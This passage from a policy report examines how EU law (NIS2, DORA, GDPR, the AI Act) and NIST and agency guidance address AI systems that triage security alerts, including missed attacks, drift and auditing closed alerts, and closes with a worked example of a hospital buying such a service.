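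It can also be unclear when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. If an AI labels an alert "malicious" at 02:00 and nobody reads the verdict until 08:00, six hours of a 24-hour deadline may already have passed. For personal data breaches, European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Under that test, a high score from an uncalibrated AI should not by itself start the reporting period. Reporting early is fairly safe, because under NIS2 notifying the authorities does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

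Other parts of both laws do bear on quality. NIS2 requires organisations to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. It also requires the final report on an incident to cover the likely cause, which could reveal that an alert was wrongly closed. Article 10 of DORA goes further by requiring financial firms to test their detection mechanisms regularly. Some firms, selected by regulators, must also undergo a staged attack on their live systems at least every three years.

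Such an exercise tests the whole SOC well, including analysts who might over-rely on its AI, but it is a poor measure of how often the AI misses attacks. If success depended on flagging a single alert, an AI that caught only 80% of attacks would still pass four times out of five. Real exercises set off more than one alert, but a test every three years would still come too late to catch most drift.

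### NIST's voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework organises its advice under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It recommends that organisations monitor an AI system's behaviour in production and plan how to override it, respond to incidents and take it out of service. It also recommends that they consider false positives, false negatives and how people and AI perform together when measuring accuracy. An organisation following this advice would test whether its analysts catch the AI's wrong verdicts. But the framework deliberately leaves the choice of tests and the acceptable level of risk to the organisation.

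The Cyber AI Profile is much closer to the daily work of a SOC. Each entry belongs to a security outcome to which the draft gives a priority from 1, the highest, to 3. These are the most relevant entries under "Defend":

| Outcome | Recommendation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring networks | "Monitor and manage agents for continued effectiveness over time" | 1 |
| Analysing possible attacks | Human review, to supplement the AI's actions and "avoid noise chasing" | 2 |
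| Estimating an attack's scope | Check estimates against ground truth, with human review | 1 |
| Informing staff | Explain the AI's findings, "including context and confidence scores" | 2 |
| Triaging incident reports | Include "human review and validation" | 1 |
| Escalating incidents | Review the AI's classifications and escalate mistakes to analysts | 2 |
| Starting recovery | "Define triggers for when to roll back an AI component" | 2 |

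These recommendations are sensible, but a SOC could follow them and still rely on AI badly. Megas and colleagues recommend giving staff confidence scores, and their introduction warns that AI can give confident but incorrect answers. But the entry on scores does not recommend checking them against outcomes, so a SOC could meet it with badly overconfident scores.

The advice on escalation has a similar gap, because someone has to notice a misclassification before they can escalate it, and an attack that the AI closes as harmless may never become an incident. The draft's advice on recovery gives accuracy and false positives as examples of what to check after an incident. In the earlier example of an AI that retrained on its own mistakes, both improved while the AI missed four times as many attacks. Adding recall on seeded attacks to those examples would be a simple improvement.

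The draft relies heavily on human review, which reflects what practitioners told NIST at the project's second workshop. According to NIST's account, participants considered a human in the loop critical for now and described it as the current standard for AI accountability. Having a human in the loop establishes who is accountable for a decision without improving the decision itself.

Megas and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which incident notifications an AI may send by itself and which a person must read first, such as those with legal implications. A security operations centre with four hours to notify a regulator would benefit from deciding this before an attack.

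The December 2025 draft was still the latest version in mid-November 2026. NIST had planned to release its next draft during 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as reviewing comments and listed no newer text. The page has a new name because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST may also remove the priorities, which is one of four options listed in slides from its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

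Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that regulators and people suing after a breach could use the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care, even though it is voluntary and still a draft. This is plausible, and it would make the vague entries more of a problem, because a company could point to a log full of human approvals as evidence of careful review even if its analysts had approved everything without reading it.

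NIST has started related work on monitoring. It published a 2026 review of how organisations monitor deployed AI and, in November, a report on a workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST will also examine how logging should change to support investigations of AI incidents. It also reports that participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The work on guidelines and logging is still planned, so a SOC cannot yet use it to decide how many closed alerts to audit.

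### Advice on industrial systems and agents

Cyber agencies give firmer advice where a wrong action could injure someone. In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The guidance keeps people responsible for safety and advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also warns about drift and about operators losing the skills they would need if the AI failed.

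In 2026, the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a companion text on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. This supports allowing an AI to isolate laptops before allowing it to shut down servers. The advice is less helpful for automatic closure of alerts, which is easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

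The World Economic Forum's 2026 advice on AI in cyber defence recommends simulating AI failure. A SOC can do this by switching the AI off, but analysts will know at once that something is wrong. Leaving the AI running while it wrongly closes alerts from planted attacks is a harder exercise, because analysts first have to discover the failure. A SOC that runs only the first exercise doesn't practise detecting the failures it is more likely to miss.

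### A hospital buys an AI triage service

An EU hospital with 800 employees, for example, might buy an AI service to triage its security alerts. The supplier's system would read the alerts, close those it classifies as harmless and pass the rest to the hospital's analysts.

NIS2 is the most important law here. It covers healthcare providers, and a hospital this large generally counts as an "essential" entity, for which the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The hospital's management must approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. The hospital must also consider the risks from its suppliers, assess whether its measures work, and meet the reporting deadlines. Buying the service does not transfer any of these duties. The details depend on national law, because NIS2 is a directive that each country implements.

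The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, since the alerts contain information about employees and perhaps patients. The hospital needs a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data. Article 32 requires the hospital to test the effectiveness of its security regularly. If an attack exposes patient records or makes them unavailable, the hospital normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority. The European Commission has proposed extending this limit to 96 hours.

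The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would probably not apply, even after December 2027, if the service was used only for cybersecurity. Annex III does list AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first as high-risk, so a hospital could have two products described as "AI triage" with very different obligations. The original Act also required every organisation using AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough, whatever the risk class. The Commission proposed softening that duty in 2025, so the hospital's lawyers would need to check the amended wording. DORA would not apply, because a hospital is not a financial firm.

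The strictest rule about wrong verdicts applies to the supplier. A supplier that runs the service for the hospital is likely to count as a managed security service provider under NIS2. A 2024 Commission regulation requires such providers to monitor their own systems in a way that minimises false positives and false negatives. It sets no limit for either, and it covers the supplier's own network rather than its customers' alerts. The regulation does set thresholds for deciding when an incident is significant, such as a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

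The hospital therefore has to assess whether its security works, but no law requires it to measure how many attacks the AI closes. It can include that measurement in its contract with the supplier. The most useful terms would give the hospital's analysts access to every closed alert, allow them to run seeded attacks, and require the supplier to report recall separately from accuracy and give notice before changing the model. The hospital should negotiate these terms before it signs, because it cannot audit the closed alerts if the supplier later refuses access to them.
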